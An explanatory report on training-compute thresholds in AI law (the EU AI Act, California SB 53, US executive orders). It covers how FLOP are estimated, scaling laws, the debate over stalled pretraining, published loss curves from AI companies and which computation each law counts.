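# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and developer safety frameworks when capability gains stop coming from larger pretraining runs

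## What a training-compute threshold is and why regulators chose one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or a company's safety policy. If a developer uses more operations than that to train an AI model, extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

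Lawmakers chose training compute as a measure in 2023 and 2024, when bigger training runs fairly reliably produced better models. The compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

### Operations and the stages of a model's life

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a week at that rate comes to 1.9×10^20 FLOP. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to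 reach the EU threshold, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns input text into a prediction. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. This gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the parameters afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the algorithm adjusts the parameters according to how those attempts score. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the answers to hundreds of millions of users can together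 take more than the training did.

When regulators set their thresholds, pretraining made up nearly all training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among big models. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute budget of its reasoning model R1 for post-training. They admitted that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. Both the EU and California include post-training in the total, but for most models of that period, the size of the pretraining run alone determined whether they crossed a threshold.

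### How to estimate a training run

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For most language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. If a model reads the same text ten times, those tokens count ten times. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, N should include only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses.

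Take a model with 200 billion active parameters (N = 2×10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (D = 1.5×10^13):

C ≈ 6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP

This is the example model from here on. Its pretraining run is 1.8 times the EU threshold and 18% of the Californian one, so on pretraining alone the EU presumes systemic risk and SB 53 does not apply. The size is realistic for a recent large model. Erben and colleagues estimate that pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

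The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula in an annex. The annex also gives a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Suppose the developer of the example model rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak, which is in the middle of the usual range. The run then takes about 53 days.

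Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 training runs for which both existed. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that margin gives a range of 1.3 to 2.3×10^25 FLOP, all of it above the EU threshold. Errors of this size could determine whether a run estimated at 1.1×10^25 FLOP crosses the threshold, but they are small compared with the tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds.

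### Scaling laws

Why should anyone care how many multiplications went into a model? The answer goes back to a regularity that researchers described around 2020. During pretraining a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is a measure of how badly it does this: the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. As developers spent more compute, loss on unseen text fell, and it fell along a smooth curve that they could draw in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

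L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the error that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to measured training runs, and α determines how quickly error falls as compute increases.

Loss falls slowly as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fits a power law with no floor on the loss and reports an exponent of about 0.054 for runs that make the best use of their compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or 0.88. Going from the EU threshold to the Californian one, a tenfold increase, would lower the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take nearly 400,000 times the compute. Developers kept paying for larger runs because modest improvements in loss have tended to go together with large improvements in what models can do, so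 a tenfold difference in compute can still matter.

Compute was also a better summary measure than model size or the amount of training data alone. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, but either extreme wastes compute. A model that is too small cannot absorb the data, and one that is too large for its data gains little from the extra parameters. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes how Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the best split in 2022, by holding 6ND equal to the budget and finding the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that give the lowest loss. If developers all split their budgets sensibly, the budget alone is a good guide to the result. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports training ordinary language models at a range of budgets and also finding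 an approximate power law for the best loss at each.

A scaling law is a curve fitted to past runs, not a law of nature, and its slope can differ from one training regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations contradicted each other if extended far enough beyond the models they had tested. A scaling law therefore supports a forecast only for a somewhat larger run with much the same recipe.

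The link between loss and capability, meaning the tasks a model can carry out, is less exact still. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct sum gets no credit. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute gives some idea of a model's average performance across many tasks but is a poor guide to its performance on any single one. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk.

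Training compute is a crude measure, but a regulator can have the figure months before there is a finished model to test, because the developer plans the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, a developer typically knows with sufficient certainty that the model will cross the threshold. The AI Act builds on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

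### Effective compute

A raw count of operations does not reflect improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, and Heim and Koessler define it as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. Suppose the developer of the example model trains a successor, again with 1.8×10^25 FLOP, but with new methods that reach any given loss with a sixth of the operations. Measured against the example model's methods, the successor's effective compute is 6 × 1.8×10^25 = 1.08×10^26 FLOP, while its actual compute is still 18% of the Californian threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's article likens the adjustment to correcting prices for inflation: one could speak of 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute" much as one speaks of 2023 dollars. The result depends on the measure of performance, because methods that reduce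 the compute needed by a factor of six on loss might reduce it by a factor of three, or of twenty, on a programming test, and there is no agreed way to choose between measures. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators against using effective compute, though they thought it suitable for companies' internal use.

### The case for compute as a first filter

By 2024, Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had made the fullest case for thresholds, and the Institute for Law & AI had reached much the same view. Both argued that regulators need an easy way to decide which few models to examine closely, and that compute was the best measure available for this. Neither thought that a count of operations shows whether a model is dangerous.

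The case for a training-compute threshold is partly practical. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its specifications or from hardware records, at almost no cost. Outsiders can check the figure too, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and those records roughly indicate the size of a run without revealing the model's design or training data. Training compute also rises with the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, at a price they concede is optimistic. A university department or small start-up will rarely come near either threshold, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it.

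A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a limit on benchmark scores. A company could train its model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the underlying ability, but if it cuts compute without changing the model's design or training algorithm, it gets a weaker and less worrying model. This argument depends on the design and algorithm staying the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that algorithms improve, but they regard this as ordinary progress, gradual enough for regulators to follow, rather than as cheating. That is fair to developers, but regulators still have a problem if better algorithms let a capable model fall below the threshold.

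In 2024, capability tests were poorly suited to filtering models, even though they come closer than training compute to measuring what regulators care about. Results shifted with the wording of a prompt or the presence of test questions in the training data. Evaluators had several competing benchmarks for the same skill and no standard among them. Thorough testing took experts and time, and a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability did not prove that the ability was absent. Most importantly, a model can't be tested until it exists, so tests can't serve as an early warning.

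Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to evaluate it. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, can start at the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. In general, they think cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Regulation in other fields also uses simple thresholds as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies very large online platforms as those with at least 45 million monthly users.

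Even at the time, Cohere, which builds language models, objected in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute is neither capability nor risk, though it granted that compute is quantifiable and verifiable. Heim and Koessler had written that the measure would lose value if scaling laws stopped holding, or if pretraining came to matter less for what a finished model can do. They thought regulators would then need to combine it with other measures, but expected any such change to take a long time.

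### From the 2023 executive order to the laws in force

The United States government was the first to use a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The companies were to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce was to define which models this covered and update the definition regularly. Until Commerce set a definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

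The same section also set a threshold for computing speed. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

The drafters of the 10^26 threshold meant it for models that did not yet exist, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The EU's legislators, who adopted the AI Act in June 2024, wanted to cover the most advanced models already on the market. By outside estimates of training compute, their 10^25 threshold covered several, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This difference in aim largely explains why the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

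The American order lasted fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement it in September 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's legislature used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered models above it if the compute also cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but on 29 September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53. The new law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models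 behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need further legislation.

In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Meanwhile, the US federal government has returned to the subject without using a compute threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has its own category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it based on classified tests of their hacking abilities, and developers take part voluntarily.

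## Whether pretraining stalled, and how far capability has separated from training-run size

Lawmakers set compute thresholds expecting the most capable models to keep coming from the largest training runs. By the end of 2024, many people in the field doubted this, usually saying that pretraining had stalled or hit a wall. That can mean that developers have stopped making their runs larger, that they are still making them larger but gaining less each time, or that pretrained models have stopped improving whatever developers try.

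Each case affects a compute threshold differently. If runs stop growing while better algorithms and data keep improving the models, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. If larger runs bring little improvement, the largest models still exceed the threshold but are hardly better than the ones just below it. If pretrained models have stopped improving, all further progress has to come from post-training and inference. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. These figures rule out the idea that pretrained models have stopped improving, but they provide much less information about the size of runs.

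### The slowdown of 2024 and early 2025

In January 2025, Nicholas Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall". He noted that major companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. News stories in late 2024 had also carried rumours that pretraining was stalling. The rumours were plausible because, in the almost two years since GPT-4, no company had released a model that clearly owed its abilities to a much larger pretraining run.

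OpenAI then released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was larger than OpenAI's earlier models, but many users thought it a modest improvement for its size and price. OpenAI had already released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and which was better than GPT-4.5 at most reasoning problems. To many observers, this looked like proof that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. People outside the companies couldn't check, because they saw only finished models, which combine the effects of pretraining and post-training.

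### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders a way to separate the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published it on 22 November 2026 with the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to compare themselves by this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token, averaged over every token in the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. On Raschka's definition, GPT-3.5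 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

Most of that improvement came in 2026. Two days after OpenAI published the figures, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR plotted 13 models by date and fitted two straight lines to the points, leaving out the unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. That factor is uncertain because there are so few models, and METR estimates a range of about 4 to 10.

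The sceptics of 2024 were largely right about OpenAI at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

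GPT-6.2 Astra's log-perplexity is about 16% lower than the 0.904 of GPT-4o, from 2024. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.054, achieving that fall through larger runs alone would take about 24 times the compute. This is only a rough guide, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to web text and much smaller models. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each point on its chart, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of better methods, and therefore can't tell whether larger runs now bring smaller gains. Raschka thinks the figures prove that pretraining is not plateauing, but would still like to see them plotted against training FLOP.

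### Doubts about the break, and explanations for it

The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. The loss on this text measures how well a model predicts code, so a developer could lower it by putting more code in the training mix, without improving the model as much in other areas. OpenAI admits that the test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

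Mowshowitz also mentions that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary and tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so a better model can appear not to have improved. If OpenAI made no correction, pretraining improved faster in 2023 and 2024 than the figures suggest, and the later acceleration is less than sevenfold. The fall in 2026 would remain, because it came long after the change.

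The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the sharp fall in loss and faults METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then finished a model code-named Spud in March 2026, just where METR's two lines meet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI had meanwhile acquired far more computing power than it was using for pretraining, so it could enlarge its runs several times in quick succession. The fall in loss would then come from OpenAI reaching a level it could have reached earlier, and it should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

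The coming months will test this. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. If log-perplexity falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in four months. At the old pace, reaching that range would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

### Anthropic's curve

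Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered with its own figures on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss curve from the first Claude model onwards in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

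These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't make Claude the better predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a model will usually have a lower loss on repetitive code than on a novel. Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's probabilities add up to 20. The loss per token is 0.8 if one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens, and 1.0 if the other's splits it into 20.

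Anthropic's curve has a different shape from OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250 between March 2023 and April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From April to November, counting the unreleased model, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The change is smaller among released models alone. Anthropic's pretraining progress has therefore sped up too, but by far less than sevenfold, which fits gw's view that much of the break in OpenAI's curve reflects OpenAI's own history. There was also no industry-wide stall in pretrained models, since Anthropic's kept improving during the years when OpenAI's barely did.

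### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan compared these losses with a measure of the finished models' capabilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic computes its own version. The table gives the loss and capability score for some of the models, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
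|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

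GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher, which is nearly half the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, which helps explain its cool reception. OpenAI had improved the pretrained model, but the reasoning models had gained more from post-training. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but scores rise by more than ten points across them.

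Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, so a gap of a few points between a Claude and a GPT model means little. Comparisons within each company avoid this problem, but they don't show that pretraining is unimportant. The models with the lowest losses in the table also have the highest scores, and loss and capability have improved together over several years.

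Over shorter periods, pretraining loss and capability scores have not improved at the same speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. The acceleration came in the middle of OpenAI's long flat stretch in pretraining loss and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but the index did not speed up to match.

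In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model that has learned to work through a problem over thousands of tokens can solve much more than its loss would suggest. If models learned most of this skill in 2024 and 2025, and gained less from it once pretraining picked up, capability could have risen steadily through both periods, driven first by this skill and then by pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

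The timing at the two companies also points to reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) splits the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started that year and still being added to. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist asks whether it came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year or more after OpenAI. Under either explanation, neither company needed a matching jump in the size of its pretraining runs to double its models' rate of improvement.

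### Claude models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan also disclosed in his post that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, published the same information on X and added that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

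The compute used to train notable models had grown fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations in early 2023 would have grown past 10^27 by the autumn of 2026. Most of the Claude models from 2026 used at most a tenth of that. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He thinks that if research keeps getting more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single model.

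However, Anthropic said only "most" and gave no totals for individual models, so its strongest ones may be above the line. It also did not explain how it counts training compute. For example, when a developer trains a small model partly on a larger model's outputs, the small model's total depends heavily on whether it includes a share of the larger model's training. Companies also continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name, which raises the question of whether the earlier operations count again.

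Outside estimates had been higher. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had put the first pretraining run for Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3×10^26 FLOP. His figures corresponded to a model with 650 billion active parameters that read 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP

In a reply to backslashN, Nesov now guesses at 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

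C ≈ 6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7×10^25 FLOP

The revision brings the run below 10^26 and shows how weak such estimates are, since modest changes to several assumptions together altered the result by a factor of four. Nesov works backwards from the price of using a model, making assumptions about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format, but now thinks a 16-bit format is more likely. Chips perform at least twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format.

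Nesov still thinks that the larger Fable and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 operations, and McCandlish's wording is consistent with that. If so, size still matters at Anthropic, whose largest models remain its most capable even though reaching a given ability takes fewer operations each year. Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If the first Fable model took 3×10^26 operations, a developer using those methods could match it with about 10^26.

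Runs may also start growing again. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5×10^27 operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Since the company is holding the run back for policy reasons, it evidently still expects some benefit from the run.

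### Where the compute goes

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

A single training run can account for only a small part of this spending. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic cost estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $10 billion in one quarter would pay for about 140 such runs. If the real cost were five times as high, one run would still take less than 4% of the quarter's spending.

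Some of the rest goes to serving customers. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Hardware is thus getting better at inference in particular, where much of the new demand lies.

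Research takes another share. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even while he plays down the size of single runs. Developers need it to test new training methods, to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the testing turns into progress. Researchers propose ideas and write the code to try them, and compute runs the trials. Neither is worth much without the other. Tadepalli adopts a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

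rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company quadruples its research compute and changes nothing else, the formula gives 4^0.45, or nearly 1.9 times the rate of progress. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share drops below half after accounting for the extra compute. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

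Compute that a company uses for experiments can therefore reduce the compute it needs to train the next model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such reductions in openly published work. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

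If the two factors multiply, the total saving is about 44-fold in six years. A developer using the methods and data of 2019 would then have needed about 8×10^26 operations, eight times the Californian threshold, to match the example model, which used 1.8×10^25. This estimate extrapolates far beyond Patel and Han's largest runs, which used 10^19 operations, about a two-millionth of the example model's. Some improvements save more at larger scale, and others save less.

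## What each law counts towards its threshold

Whether a model like Anthropic's stays below 10^26 operations depends partly on which computation is counted, and two careful people can reach quite different totals for the same model. The European Commission has published detailed instructions on what to include, while California's legislature covered it in one sentence. For the example model, most of the choices change the total by about a third or less, but counting the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs become training data can multiply it several times.

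### The EU presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission will not exempt a highly capable model on the ground that its developer has added safeguards. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

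EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left this rule unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly postpones and simplifies the rules for high-risk AI systems. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, which include those on systemic risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has the 10^25 figure. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had made no commitment by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

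### What the Commission includes and leaves out

Article 51 does not define "cumulative". Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

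A developer must count any computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, as well as the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data it later discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. When a developer builds on existing weights, by merging several models or by starting a new run from an old model, it must also count the compute used to produce those weights.

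The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but these rules cover most of it. The compute used for parameter updates counts directly. The attempts that the model produces during reinforcement learning are private data generated for its own training, so on a natural reading the compute used to generate them also counts, whether or not the developer keeps them.

The European Commission also lists compute that a provider may leave out:

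- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text
- evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only benefit is what people learned from them
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores attempts, or a value function, which predicts how well an attempt will turn out
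- repeating calculations to save memory

The last exclusion can leave a large amount of compute uncounted. During training, a chip has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. If memory is short, the developer can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter for each token. This would raise the actual work of pretraining the example model from 1.8×10^25 to 2.4×10^25 FLOP, but the provider could still report the lower figure.

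All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Switching from 16-bit to faster 8-bit training therefore makes the same number of operations cheaper, but doesn't change how much they count towards the threshold.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, Erben and colleagues had recommended counting compute by default and excluding it only under clear criteria. Their default was narrower than the Commission's because it covered only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. They also warned that any definition encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. They thought that writing a separate rule for each technique would not solve this, because new techniques can appear in less than a year.

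### The example model after reinforcement learning

Pretraining took the example model to 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Suppose its developer now uses reinforcement learning, and that the attempts it trains on contain 2 trillion tokens (2×10^12). Generating a token takes only the forward pass, so it costs two operations per parameter rather than the six needed for training. With 200 billion active parameters, the two steps cost:

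Generation: 2 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^12) = 0.8×10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^12) = 2.4×10^24 FLOP

Reinforcement learning adds 3.2×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 2.1×10^25. If the developer left out generation, it would report 2.0×10^25.

Discarded attempts make a larger difference. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, and all are about equally long, the model has to generate 20 trillion tokens to yield 2 trillion for training. Generation then takes 8×10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as training on the kept attempts.

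Suppose also that a larger teacher model generated one trillion of the example model's 15 trillion pretraining tokens, and that the developer kept this text private. The teacher has one trillion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training took 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Generating the text took another 2×10^24 FLOP. The table shows cumulative totals.

| Compute included | Running total (FLOP) |
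|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.80×10^25 |
| Training on the attempts that the developer kept | 2.04×10^25 |
| Generating those attempts | 2.12×10^25 |
| Generating nine discarded attempts for each one kept | 2.84×10^25 |
| The teacher's writing of one trillion tokens | 3.04×10^25 |
| The teacher's own training | 15.04×10^25 |

Under the Commission's rules, the developer would report 3.0×10^25 FLOP. It has to count the compute the teacher model used to generate text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher's training would make the total five times as large and put the model above California's threshold as well.

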